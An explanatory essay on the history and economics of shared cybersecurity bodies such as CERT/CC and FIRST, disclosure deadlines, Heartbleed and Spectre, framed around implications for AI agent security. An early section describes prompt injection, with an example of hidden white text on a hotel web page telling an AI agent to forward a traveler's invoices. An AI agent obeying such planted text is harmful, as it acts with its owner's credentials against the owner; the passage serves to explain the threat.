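# What cybersecurity consortia achieved and what that implies for AI agent security

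## What shared-security bodies do and why they are hard to fund

A shared-security body is an organization through which several parties jointly produce security work that they all use. Governments, software companies and volunteers have run such bodies since 1988. These bodies help victims of attacks, keep public lists of software weaknesses, coordinate fixes among competing companies and pay for work on code that anyone may use for free. Companies are now founding similar bodies for AI agents, so it is useful to know what the older ones delivered, what stalled them, and whether the same arrangements would work for agents.

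### Flaws, patches and agents

A messaging app, a web browser and a hospital's records system might all contain the same small piece of free code for opening picture files. The code reserves memory according to the size listed in each file, without checking that the size is correct. An attacker can therefore send a picture that lists a small size but contains much more data. The excess spills into neighboring memory, where the device may run it as a program. The missing check is a vulnerability, or flaw, which is a weakness an attacker can use to make a system do what its owner forbids. The doctored picture is an exploit, the means of using the flaw. The maintainer, the person or group that looks after the code, adds the check and releases the corrected version as a patch. Users are protected only after the makers of the app, the browser and the records system learn of the patch and build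 it in, and the users install the update.

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools and credentials that takes actions over many steps with little human direction. Someone who asks an agent to arrange a trip may give it access to email, a calendar and a payment card, and the agent then searches for flights, compares hotels and pays. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. These tools have the same kinds of flaws as other software.

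Agents also have a weakness of their own called prompt injection, in which someone places text where an AI system will read it, written so that the system treats it as an instruction. A hotel's web page might contain a line, in white letters on a white background, telling any AI reader to forward the traveler's recent invoices to a certain address. The model receives its owner's request and the page's text as one stream of words and can't reliably tell which parts are commands. If it complies, it acts with the owner's credentials. Developers can train models to resist such text and restrict what an agent may do without approval. But unlike the flaw in the picture code, a successful injection may involve no faulty line of code for a maintainer to correct.

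### What the bodies produce

Shared-security bodies are most usefully classified by what they produce, though one body may produce several things. For example, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University began as a response service, but the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) noted that it also talked to vendors about weaknesses in their software.

| Output | What users get | Example | Can the body shut out those who do not pay? |
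|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Expert help during an attack | CERT/CC | Partly: a team can limit whom it serves, but stopping an attack early spares others too |
| Names and scores | One identifier for each known flaw, and a severity rating | CVE, the public list of flaws | No |
| Coordination | Contacts and common procedures among response teams | FIRST, the international association of such teams | Partly: membership has limits, but the benefits spread |
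| Shared data | Reports of attacks on other firms | FS-ISAC, the financial industry's exchange | Yes |
| Funding | Money and staff for open-source code | OpenSSF, a foundation with corporate members | No |
| Rules | Minimum requirements for a product or service | The CA/Browser Forum, for the certificates that vouch for websites | No |

The last column explains much of why these bodies are hard to fund. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists several features used to define a public good, and two matter here. Nobody can easily exclude others from the benefit, and one person's use leaves no less for others. A public list of security flaws has both features, while a members-only data exchange, like a theater performance, has only the second and can therefore charge for access.

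### Why a group that would gain may still not pay

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, even if they are all rational and agree on the goal. Before the 1960s, many economists and political scientists had assumed that they would. A member gains from paying the full cost of a shared good only if that member's share of the group's benefit is worth more than the full cost.

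Suppose a response team costs 10 a year and saves each of 20 firms 2. The group gains 40 for 10, so the team is worth having. But a firm that paid alone would spend 10 to save 2, since its fraction of the benefit is 0.05 and C/V is 0.25. If all 20 split the bill, each pays 0.50 and comes out 1.50 ahead. A firm that stays out while the other 19 pay does even better, because it keeps the full 2 and the others each pay only slightly more, about 0.53. This is free-riding, the use of a shared good without paying a share of its cost.

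Olson left open the possibility that such a team could exist. Twenty equal firms probably make what Olson called an "intermediate" group, in which no member would pay alone but members are few enough to notice who is paying. Such a group may or may not fund the team, and it can't do so without some coordination. Six of the firms could fund the team and each end up about 0.3 ahead, while the other 14 used it for free. If two of the six then left, the remaining four would be paying 2.5 each to save 2, and the team would close. Each of the six therefore has a reason to stay, though each would rather have been one of the 14 that paid nothing.

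If one firm instead saves 12 and the other 19 save about 1.5 each, the total is still 40, but the large firm will pay the 10 by itself. Olson called this a "privileged" group and described a tendency in it for "exploitation" of the great by the small. The small firms get the service for free, but the large firm receives only 30 percent of the benefit, so it has no reason to pay for any extension that returns less than about 3.3 to the group for each 1 spent. The group as a whole would gain from any extension that returned more than 1. The service also depends on one firm's budget, and if that firm stopped paying, none of the others would pay for it alone.

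The millions of people who run a common piece of software form what Olson called a "latent" group. No single contribution is noticeable, so Olson expected such groups to provide nothing without coercion or a "selective incentive", a reward or penalty that depends on whether each member pays. Olson's later dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), compares these devices to taxes and gives examples such as unions that make membership a condition of employment and professional associations that offer certification, insurance and publications. A security body can offer early warnings or a vote on its rules, though offering a vote is awkward because it funds the body by selling influence over it.

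The political scientist Elinor Ostrom recalls that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis", but her field studies found groups that managed shared natural resources without state regulation or private ownership. These findings are good evidence that collective efforts don't always fail, though they apply imperfectly to a public flaw list, whose users are mostly strangers to one another. Experiments reviewed by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also suggest that the social motivation to contribute weakens as groups grow. Olson himself warned that his theory is not much use for studying philanthropic organizations, so it is a poor fit for volunteers who maintain code out of pride or goodwill and a better guide to what companies will pay.

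### How efforts combine

Olson's calculation treats a shared good as something a group either buys or goes without. Security also depends on how the members' efforts combine. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, compares three cases, using a city's defenses as the example. Reliability may depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, as with a wall whose strength reflects all the builders' work. It may depend on the weakest member's effort, as with a wall that is only as good as its lowest point, or on the best member's effort, as with several walls of which only the highest counts.

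In Varian's model, each firm weighs the cost of its own effort against the value it gets from a working system, multiplied by the chance that the system works. Suppose effort costs 1 per unit, and each unit cuts the chance of failure by about 63 percent. If firm A gets 10 from a working system and firm B gets 2, then A acting alone would stop at 2.3 units, for a 90 percent chance of success, and B acting alone would stop at 0.7 units, for a 50 percent chance.

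| What decides reliability | Effort by A and B | Chance that the system works | Chance at the level best for both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | 2.3 and 0 | 90% | 92% |
| Weakest member | 0.7 and 0.7 | 50% | 83% |
| Best member | 2.3 and 0 | 90% | 92% |

When security depends on the firms' total effort, A, the firm with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, does all the work and B does none. A still does too little, because it ignores what B would gain from more effort. The result is the same when security depends on the best member. When it depends on the weakest member, B does too little, and A has no reason to exceed B's level because the extra effort would be wasted. The loss is also much larger in this case. If both firms raised their effort to the jointly best level, A would gain about 2.2 and B would lose about 0.4, so A could pay B to do more and both would be better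 off. This is one argument for rich companies to fund the maintainers of small projects their products depend on.

Shared-security work depends on members' efforts in different ways. Review of shared code is roughly a sum of efforts, since more readers find more flaws. A correct patch is closer to a best effort, since one good patch serves everybody. Web certificates depend on the weakest member, because browsers accept certificates from many issuers and one careless issuer can vouch for an impostor of any site. Varian found that when members' costs differ, adding members makes a sum-of-efforts system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable. The weakest-link shortfall disappears only if all members are identical.

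Where security depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, Varian proposes fining whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply, by an amount equal to the losses that a failure causes the others. Where it depends on the weakest link, he proposes a standard of due care, with liability for those who fall below it. A body that writes minimum requirements supplies the standard but usually not the liability. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of options for governing AI systems in use, points out that an industry body can bind its members but not a provider that declines to join. If security depends on the weakest link, that provider may determine how secure everyone is.

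### When the wrong party bears the loss

Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) frames the problem in terms of who suffers when security fails. Anderson recalled in the retrospective *Security Economics* that the paper is often taken as the start of that field. Its leading example is fraud at cash machines. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks suffered much less fraud even though they spent less on security. A comparison of a few countries cannot rule out other causes, but the lower American spending makes it unlikely that the European banks' problem was simply a lack of resources.

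Anderson argues that problems arise when the party able to protect a system is not the party that loses when it fails. Anderson takes the example of home computers from Varian. A user might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own machine, but would hardly spend $1 to stop an attacker from using that machine against Amazon or Microsoft. Varian proposed charging the operators of the networks that the hostile traffic comes from, since they can put pressure on their customers.

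Buyers' ignorance adds to the difficulty. Anderson uses the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market in which half the cars are worth $3,000, half are worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer $2,000, the owners of good cars withdraw, and the price falls to $1,000. Software buyers face much the same problem when they cannot tell a secure product from an insecure one. Public names and scores for flaws give buyers some of the missing information, but they also give vendors a motive to influence what the public sees.

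### Vendor capture and ordinary participation

Vendor capture occurs when companies steer the rules or output of a shared body that is meant to scrutinize their products. The idea comes from the study of government regulators. The economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, industry acquires regulation and that it works mainly for industry's benefit. Software and AI meet all three conditions that, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), increase the risk: innovation is fast, companies know far more than their overseers, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

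Anderson explains that under the American government's older "Orange Book" scheme, the government evaluated the security of products it meant to rely on. Later European and international schemes let the vendor choose and pay the evaluator, so vendors could look for the most lenient one. Anderson had been involved in about six disputed evaluations under the international scheme and found none of them satisfactory. This is one expert's experience of disputed cases, so it doesn't show how often evaluators gave in to vendors, but their incentive to do so is clear.

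Industry participation in a body is weak evidence that the industry has captured it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes such participation as common in European product regulation, and a body that rates flaws needs engineers who know the products. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test for regulators. Someone alleging capture should offer an account of the public interest that others can dispute, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry, and show that the industry intended the change and pursued it effectively enough to have caused a good part of it. Showing that the industry benefited is not enough. Moss and Carpenter's concluding chapter, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, gives a cautionary example, the American radio regulator's refusal in 1927 to widen the broadcast band. This was long a textbook case of capture,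 but a closer look at the record found no improper pressure from broadcasters, and listeners and manufacturers had also supported the decision.

The test needs some adapting for shared-security bodies, which often have no statute behind them. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring the public interest from the laws that legislators passed. A body's charter can serve the same purpose. Suppose the charter commits the body to recording every known flaw. If a vendor's engineers use test results to persuade a scoring committee that a flaw is hard to exploit, and the committee lowers the score, that is ordinary participation. If the body changes its rules to let vendors leave out a class of flaws, and its minutes or correspondence show that vendors pressed for the change to keep those flaws off the list, that is evidence of capture. A threat to withdraw funding would strengthen that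 evidence.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where the public still gains on balance, from strong capture, where the public would be better off without the arrangement or with a complete replacement. The response team from the earlier example yields 40 and costs 10. If vendors' influence destroyed 12 of that value, the team would still be worth keeping and reforming, but if it destroyed 35, the firms would do better to close it and start again. Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring proof of intent will miss some real cases. The requirement is especially likely to miss what the same volume calls cultural capture, in which overseers come to share the industry's outlook and sincerely believe they are serving the public.

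## Emergency response teams and the rules for disclosing flaws, 1988 to 2018

The oldest of these bodies was created after an emergency that no one was responsible for handling. On the evening of November 2, 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself between computers without anyone's help. The internet then had about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities, laboratories and government sites. According to *The 1988 Morris worm, the internet's first cyberattack*, a history by the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Morris realized that the worm was spreading much faster than he had intended and, with a friend at Harvard, sent out anonymous instructions for killing it. The worm had already clogged the network, and the instructions arrived too late.

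### The fight against the Morris worm

The worm could enter a computer in four ways, according to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), an audit for the US Congress. It exploited flaws in two common programs, sendmail (which delivers mail) and fingerd (which looks up information about users). It also guessed passwords and used a convenience feature that let computers on a local network accept connections from one another without a password. The worm destroyed no files, but it kept copying itself until machines became extremely slow.

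Nobody knows how many computers the Morris worm infected. The usual figure of 6,000 comes from applying the estimated infection rate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 10 percent, to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who polled users thought 1,000 to 3,000 more likely, and estimated the losses at between $100,000 and $10 million. GAO explained that there was no official count partly because no organization was responsible for making one.

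A patch for sendmail was out on Thursday morning, and by late that night researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had posted patches for both programs. Most sites were clean by Friday evening. Two scientists at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon agency that had created the internet's first network, spent 72 hours passing findings between the universities that were analyzing the worm. Livermore cut its 825 unclassified computers off from the internet early on Thursday, and the worm infected only six of them. Other institutions then called Livermore for advice. Experts at a government post-mortem on November 8 concluded that university researchers had done most of the work and that government staff had played a small part.

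But many sites could not find out what the researchers knew. Users didn't know whom to tell about the worm. Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting advice about fixes and had no expert on site to judge which was reliable. A Purdue University researcher found that people had duplicated one another's work and failed to share what they learned. According to *Computer Security* in Communications of the ACM, a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away. Sites that disconnected from the network for safety also cut themselves off from news of the patches. Reviewers in a post-mortem published by the National Security Archive worried that the patches had traveled over the same network the worm was attacking. They proposed a bank of telephone lines playing recorded instructions, and a standing response team.

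This is what one would expect of work that depends on the single best effort. The second and third groups to write a patch added little, and a site that couldn't tell the good patch from a bad one gained nothing from any of them. The network had enough skilled people but lacked a known place to send reports and someone trusted to say which fix worked.

### The founding of CERT/CC

Six days after the attack, the two DARPA scientists, William Scherlis and Stephen Squires, sent the agency's head a confidential memo proposing a team on duty around the clock. On November 14, according to Claims Journal (2015), DARPA's deputy director for research ran into the head of the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded center at Carnegie Mellon University, and the two agreed to start the team there. DARPA announced the team in December, and the first emergency call came the night of the announcement.

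The announcement by DARPA (1988) gave the team two jobs. In an emergency, it would help internet researchers by connecting experts, affected users and government authorities. Between emergencies, the research community would report flaws to it and get them repaired. DARPA reasoned that no single organization could employ experts in every kind of computer and network, so the center in Pittsburgh would coordinate experts who worked elsewhere. DARPA expected other communities to copy the arrangement. Two years later, the National Research Council described the aim as "a more systematic and structured response" than the informal network had managed, and warned that no team had yet faced an emergency on the scale of the worm.

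According to *CERT* (1990), an article in the Software Engineering Institute's own magazine, the center offered a single 24-hour telephone number and had more than 600 contacts in industry, government and research. Most of the incidents it handled came from weak passwords and from known fixes that sites had not installed. Sometimes it told a site about a break-in before the site's own staff had noticed. This is the center's own account, and it describes activity but gives little evidence of how much harm the center prevented.

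CERT/CC also had no power to make sites install patches or vendors write them. More than a month after the worm, several vendors had reportedly still not supplied patches for sendmail and fingerd. Officials at one large vendor told GAO that a single fix could require about 12 different patches for its various machines, that careless patches introduced new flaws, and that sending a patch to thousands of customers could cost millions of dollars. GAO thought the problem too big for any one agency and recommended that the President's science adviser set up an interagency group to direct internet security, a policy role that CERT/CC lacked.

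### Why teams multiplied, and what FIRST was for

Other agencies soon founded teams. The Department of Energy opened one at Livermore in February 1989 to serve more than 100,000 computers at over 70 sites, some of them classified. The Defense Communications Agency set up another for users of the military's unclassified network, because nobody was distributing security fixes to them. The reasons were partly practical, since an outside team could hardly work on classified machines. Trust also mattered, because an organization that has just suffered a break-in has to reveal its weaknesses to the responders, and it will do so more readily if they answer to it. Scherlis later called the spread of teams a success and said that with a single central team, "Nobody would trust that team sufficiently."

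As response teams multiplied, the original problem of coordination returned, this time between the teams. In October 1989 the WANK worm, which displayed an anti-nuclear slogan, spread through networks used by NASA and the Department of Energy. By then there were several response teams, each with its own funding, reporting rules and users to serve. According to FIRST's own history, differences in language, time zone and national conventions made it hard for teams to work together, and the worm exposed the need for better communication.

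The teams founded FIRST in 1990 to meet that need. It gives each team a list of counterparts whom other members have vouched for and holds meetings where teams get to know one another, but it does not respond to attacks itself. An early FIRST press package lists the US Air Force's team, a British government team and CERT/CC among the members, and gives a US government standards institute as the secretariat's address. FIRST began as a small group of mostly government teams. By about 2015 it had 313 teams in 68 countries, 72 of them in the United States, and its members included banks, universities and software vendors. It has since passed 700 teams.

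FIRST also gave its members common working methods. Its service frameworks list and define the services a response team may offer, such as analyzing malicious software or warning users, with a separate framework for teams that handle flaws in their own company's products. A government setting up a national team can use the list to decide what to offer first, and teams can use the definitions to agree on what terms such as "incident analysis" mean. FIRST also maintains CVSS, a system for scoring the severity of flaws.

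Its Traffic Light Protocol deals with a more delicate matter, how far a piece of information may travel. The sender marks each message with a color:

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the people who receive it directly |
| Amber | The recipient's organization and its clients, where they need to know (a stricter version leaves out the clients) |
| Green | The wider security community, but not the public |
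| Clear | Anyone |

Suppose a bank's team learns the internet address an attacker is using. If the team marks the address green, other teams can block it. If it marks the address red because publicity would alert the attacker, recipients may not pass it on. No court enforces these labels, but a team that ignores them risks receiving less information in future. That penalty matters among a few hundred teams that know one another but is weak among strangers.

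### The quarrel over secrecy

In October 1988, Berkeley sent out a fix for a flaw in FTPD, a program for transferring files. Anyone who studied the fix could work out the flaw. In November and December, intruders used the flaw to enter computers at Livermore and at Mitre, a research organization. Mitre had patched many of its machines but missed the one the intruders found. Livermore had patched its Berkeley systems, but the maker of its other computers had not released a patch, and Livermore lacked the source code to write its own. GAO described the result as a race between intruders and the people installing the fix.

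Coordinated disclosure is meant to delay that race until every vendor is ready. The finder of a flaw privately tells the product's maker, they agree on a date, and they publish when a fix is ready or the date passes. The period of secrecy before publication is called the embargo. CERT/CC worked privately with vendors from its early years, but at first it had no fixed date for publishing. IT World Canada's *U.S. centre steps up disclosure of security holes* reported that until 2000 CERT/CC issued advisories only on flaws it considered especially serious.

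Administrators complained that the advisories were too vague to act on. According to an article published by USENIX, an association of computing professionals, CERT advisories belonged to the least informative of three classes of disclosure and often left administrators unable to fix the problem themselves. In November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list where anyone could post the full details of a flaw. Goerzen and Coleman report in *From subversives to CEOs* that the first message in its archive was about a recent CERT advisory, and that the first person to reply praised it for giving exactly the information wanted "without a bunch of legal noise". Subscribers from NASA, universities and the hacker underground posted to the list.

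The practice became known as full disclosure. Rauch (1999), a founder of SecurityFocus, which hosted Bugtraq, defended it in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*. Rauch argued that attackers had often been using a flaw for months or years before anyone told the vendor, whereas secrecy assumes that the honest finder got there first. Exploits also tended to appear between the private report and the patch. On this view, an administrator who knows about an unpatched flaw can at least switch off the affected service. Critics answered that most administrators were too busy to do this, and that publishing working exploits mainly helped attackers.

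Rauch's evidence was mixed. Rauch pointed to a published exploit for Microsoft's web server that put millions of machines at risk but led to relatively few attacks. This was only one case, and nobody knew how many attacks had gone unnoticed. Rauch also claimed that open discussion had taught programmers to avoid buffer overflows, the kind of flaw in the earlier picture-code example, and had reduced new exploits of this kind to very few. The decline did not last, and *Reflecting on the Internet Worm at 35* (2023), from Purdue's security research center CERIAS, still listed buffer overflows among the well-known flaws that let attackers in. The argument about earlier discovery has held up better, as the Heartbleed case shows.

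The two sides also differed less in practice than in their slogans. Rauch noted that many people who posted to Bugtraq told the vendor first, and the list encouraged this. But these posters refused to let the vendor decide when, or whether, the public would hear about the flaw.

### The deadlines

In October 2000 CERT/CC stopped waiting indefinitely for patches. *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan 2000), posted to Bugtraq, announced that the center would publish every flaw reported to it 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It could publish earlier if attackers were already using the flaw, or later if the repair meant changing an established technical standard. Government Technology noted at the time that CERT/CC would still withhold exploit code. The policy combined the full-disclosure side's deadline with the other side's private notice to vendors.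 CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day deadline.

Researchers set their own disclosure deadlines. In 2000, the hacker known as Rain Forest Puppy posted a policy to Bugtraq that gave vendors five working days to reply to the person who had reported a flaw, as Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* recounts. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in widely used products, started work in 2014 and settled on giving vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it.

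| Rule | Time the vendor has | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Rain Forest Puppy, 2000 | 5 working days to reply | The finder is free to publish |
| CERT/CC, 2000 to the present | 45 days from the report | CERT/CC publishes the flaw, patched or not |
| Google Project Zero, current rule | 90 days from the report | Google publishes at the deadline, or 30 days after the fix if the fix comes first |

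The extra 30 days (Google Project Zero, 2019) give users time to install the patch before attackers can read the details, and they reward vendors that finish on time. If a vendor releases its fix on day 85, the details stay private until day 115, but if it has no fix on day 90, they become public at once.

A disclosure deadline works because the finder can publish the flaw without anyone's permission, which makes the deadline easy to enforce and hard for vendors to influence. But finders also have their own interests. Google competes with many of the companies that receive its reports, and a strict deadline embarrasses them. The main protection against abuse is a published rule that applies to everyone's products, including Google's own.

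### A disclosure step by step

A messaging app, a web browser and a hospital's records system all use the picture-opening code from the earlier example. A researcher finds that it is missing a size check and reports the flaw to CERT/CC.

1. On March 1 the researcher sends CERT/CC a description and a picture file that triggers the flaw. CERT/CC confirms the problem and opens a numbered case. The deadline is April 15.
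2. CERT/CC works out whose products contain the code and contacts the maintainer and the three vendors. Its instructions for vendors, *Responding to a CERT/CC Vulnerability Notification*, ask them to reply by email with the case number in the subject line.
3. Each vendor tries the picture file on its own product and reports whether the product fails. The maintainer writes the missing check, and the vendors test it. The flaw receives a CVE identifier, so that all the later notices refer to it by the same name.
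4. The parties settle on a date. The hospital vendor, which must retest its whole system, may ask for longer. CERT/CC will negotiate, but it makes the final decision according to what it thinks best for the community as a whole. If attackers start using the flaw, it can publish immediately.
5. On the agreed date the maintainer and vendors release their patches together. CERT/CC publishes a notice that credits the researcher.
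6. Users install the updates. Until they do, they are less safe than they were in February, because the flaw is now public.

If the hospital vendor misses April 15, CERT/CC can publish the flaw anyway. The hospital then knows it is exposed and can block incoming picture files while it waits for a fix, but attackers also learn about the flaw.

Under Project Zero's rule the deadline would be May 30, and if the patch came out on April 10 the details would follow on May 10. But in this example the maintainer's patch would not yet protect the people using the app. Project Zero's Willis (2025) draws attention to this delay between one company fixing a flaw and the next company including the fix in its product. In 2025 the team began a trial in which it announces, within about a week of each report, which vendor it has told and when the deadline falls. The announcement gives no technical details,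 but it lets the companies downstream know that a fix is coming and lets the public see how quickly the supplier responds. The trial was still running in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed flaws reported to Apple on October 30, with a deadline of January 28, 2027.

### Does disclosure make vendors patch faster?

Defenders of deadlines assume that publicity, or the threat of it, makes vendors patch faster. The best-known test is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2006), which combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus to compare how long vendors took to patch flaws that were already public and flaws that only they had been told about. It found that on any given day, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was about 2.4 times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. Immediate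 disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), likewise found that disclosure made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely at any given moment.

A faster patch does not by itself justify immediate disclosure. Suppose a vendor would take 60 days to patch a secret flaw and 31 days to patch a public one. Disclosure leaves users exposed for 31 days to every attacker, while secrecy leaves them exposed for 60 days to only those attackers who found the flaw independently. Disclosure therefore leads to fewer attacks only if a secret flaw attracts more than about half (31/60) as many attacks per day as a public one, which seems unlikely for most flaws. A disclosure deadline is better if vendors believe it will be enforced, because it puts some of the same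 pressure on them while the flaw is still secret. But the 29-day figure measures the effect of actual disclosure, not the effect of threatening to disclose after 45 or 90 days.

The study also found that vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. Arora and colleagues suggest that CERT/CC communicated better with vendors and gave them useful analysis. That is plausible, and by about 2015 the center had secure channels to some 800 software developers. But CERT/CC's cases may also have differed from the rest in ways the data do not record. Krishnan and Yang worked at Carnegie Mellon, CERT/CC's home university, which makes an independent check more valuable but is no reason to reject the finding.

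*Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, tried to check the finding using the data that the four had released, which cover 2001 to 2003 and record 2,081 patches. In the raw figures, public flaws stayed unpatched for longer than private ones, the opposite of the published result. The blogger suggests that this is because finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix dangerous flaws first. After fitting a model to allow for this, the blogger concludes that patches for private reports took 35 percent longer on average, with a difference of about 13 percent for severe flaws and 90 percent for minor ones. A revised model gave an average of 63 percent. Both models fitted the data poorly.

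The printed output does not seem to support even that conclusion. In this type of model a positive coefficient means a quicker patch. Severe flaws and open-source vendors have positive coefficients, in line with Arora and colleagues' findings, but private disclosure does too. For a flaw of average severity, the coefficients imply that vendors patched private reports at about 2.8 times the rate of public ones in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002 and 0.7 times in 2003, so only the 2003 figure favors public disclosure. Either the post has the variable's label reversed or the blogger misread the sign. The published study remains the better evidence that public disclosure speeds up vendors, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how the analyst treats flaws that were first private and then became public. The data also predate automatic updates and Project Zero, so they are weak evidence of how fast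 vendors patch now.

### Selling early warnings

Coordination costs money, and CERT/CC could not charge for public notices that anyone could read for free. It could, however, sell knowledge of flaws before publication. The Internet Security Alliance, a joint venture of Carnegie Mellon's institute, CERT/CC and an electronics trade association, charged companies $25,000 for full membership and $3,000 for associate membership. Members such as Boeing and FedEx received threat reports, and CERT/CC's policy allowed it to warn them of flaws early. These early warnings were a selective incentive in Olson's sense.

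Around the start of 2003, a British firm, Next Generation Security Software, discovered that CERT/CC had told paying sponsors about six of its findings before any patches existed. *Security Flaw Finder Severs Ties with CERT* reported that the firm had 11 employees and had published 49 alerts in 2002. The firm stopped sharing findings with CERT/CC until the center signed a confidentiality agreement. Mark Litchfield, a co-founder, objected that others were profiting from the firm's unpaid work and that nobody could tell who was receiving the warnings. Jeff Carpenter, CERT/CC's manager, replied that the policy had been public for more than two years, that the center made no profit, and that operators of vital systems should sometimes get warnings first.

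Both had a point. A power company that learns of a flaw early can protect millions of people. But the center chose its early recipients partly by who paid, and a fee of $25,000 is a poor measure of how much the public depends on a company. The arrangement also risked making researchers less willing to bring their findings to CERT/CC, and it needed that willingness most. The center's critics had interests of their own too. In *Secunia Moves to Displace CERT, SecurityFocus*, an executive at Secunia, which was launching a competing mailing list, accused SecurityFocus of delaying information to benefit paying subscribers after the security company Symantec bought it. If that was accurate, SecurityFocus, the home of full disclosure, was also making money from early access.

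Sponsors never replaced the government as the main funder of the CERT division at Carnegie Mellon. In 2003 the Department of Homeland Security used the division as the model for a federal response team, US-CERT. By about 2015 the division had 250 staff and a budget of $70 million, mostly federal, and had moved much of its effort into research and training. It had kept to the direction DARPA set for it, including its dependence on one main funder.

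### Heartbleed and the limits of a shared secret

Each party that joins an embargo makes it harder to keep. If each has a 1 percent chance of leaking, the secret has about a 10 percent chance of getting out when 10 parties share it and about a 63 percent chance when 100 do. When thousands of companies use the flawed code, the people coordinating the disclosure therefore have to choose which companies to leave out.

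Heartbleed was such a flaw in OpenSSL, a chronically underfunded encryption library that a large share of the world's websites relied on. It let an attacker read pieces of a server's memory, including passwords and sometimes the private key that proves the site's identity. The mistake had been in released versions for about two years when two groups found it within weeks of each other, which strongly supports Rauch's point that an honest finder should not expect to be the only one to find a flaw. The order of events below comes from *Heartbleed Disclosure Timeline Revealed*, bennyboy64's summary of reporting by the *Sydney Morning Herald*, and from the Illawarra Mercury's *Google selfish over Heartbleed security bug disclosure*.

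| Party | When it learned, in 2014 |
|---|---|
| Google | Found the flaw by March 21 |
| OpenSSL | April 1, from Google |
| Codenomicon, a Finnish testing firm | Found the flaw independently on April 3 |
| Red Hat, a Linux company | Late on April 6, from OpenSSL |
| SuSE, Debian, FreeBSD and AltLinux, which distribute operating systems | Early on April 7, from Red Hat |
| Facebook and the content delivery networks Akamai and CloudFlare | Before publication |
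| Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Juniper, Twitter, Yahoo, Ubuntu, CERT Australia | On publication, April 7 |

OpenSSL published earlier than planned. A participant on Openwall's security mailing list (2014) believed it had done so about two days early because a second independent report made it likely that attackers also knew of the flaw. This was one person's reconstruction, made the following day, but it fits the dates.

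The official coordinators played almost no part. Codenomicon told Finland's national security center, which told OpenSSL and nobody else. DARPA had founded CERT/CC to be the focal point for repairing flaws, but the Finnish center later said on the Openwall list that it had asked CERT/CC for a CVE identifier for "a critical issue in OpenSSL" without giving it any details.

Telling content delivery networks first made sense because they sit in front of many websites, so a patch at CloudFlare protected all its customers at once. In The Verge's *How do you fix two thirds of the web in secret*, the researcher Nicholas Weaver argued that these networks needed a head start because stealing a key leaves no trace. The same reasoning would have put Amazon's cloud service near the top of the list, along with Cisco and Juniper, whose routers and remote-access equipment are slow to update. Yet all three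 learned of the flaw when the public did, while Facebook, which protected only its own users, was told early. The choices seem to have resulted more from personal contacts and haste than from any plan to favor large companies.

### Spectre and Meltdown

In June 2017 Jann Horn of Project Zero told the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm about the flaws later named Spectre and Meltdown. Modern processors guess which instructions will come next and run them ahead of time. Horn, and other researchers working independently, showed that a program could use the traces left by wrong guesses to read memory it should not have access to. The flaws were in the design of the hardware, so makers of operating systems, browsers and cloud services had to change their products to work around them.

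Project Zero let the embargo run far past its usual 90 days, to January 9, 2018. The embargo broke on January 3, after outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system, whose development is public, and worked out what they were for. The largest cloud companies had spent months preparing. Many smaller ones had been told nothing and started preparing only that week. Intel acknowledged to members of Congress that it had not told US-CERT before the news came out, saying it knew of no attacks using the flaws. It had told some of its customers, reportedly including Chinese companies. CERT/CC, also caught unprepared, at first advised users to replace their processors, then changed its advice to installing updates.

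The length of the embargo was probably necessary. Operating systems had to change how they separate their own memory from that of running programs, and an announcement in September 2017 would have left nearly everyone exposed without a remedy. Telling only a few parties was necessary for the same reason. Leaving out CERT/CC is harder to defend. By the arithmetic above, including it would have added about 1 percentage point to the risk of a leak, and its purpose is to advise everyone else. With notice, it could have had correct advice ready on the first day and argued for the smaller cloud companies, which had no one to represent them.

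The vendors bypassed the shared bodies and ran the embargo themselves. By Carpenter and Moss's test this was not vendor capture, because Intel and Google had not bent any shared body's rules in their favor. The result can resemble capture, since the maker of the faulty product decides who learns about the fault, but the remedy is different. Reforming CERT/CC's rules would achieve little if vendors can choose not to contact it. A government could require vendors to notify a coordinator, or a coordinator could become useful enough that vendors want to.

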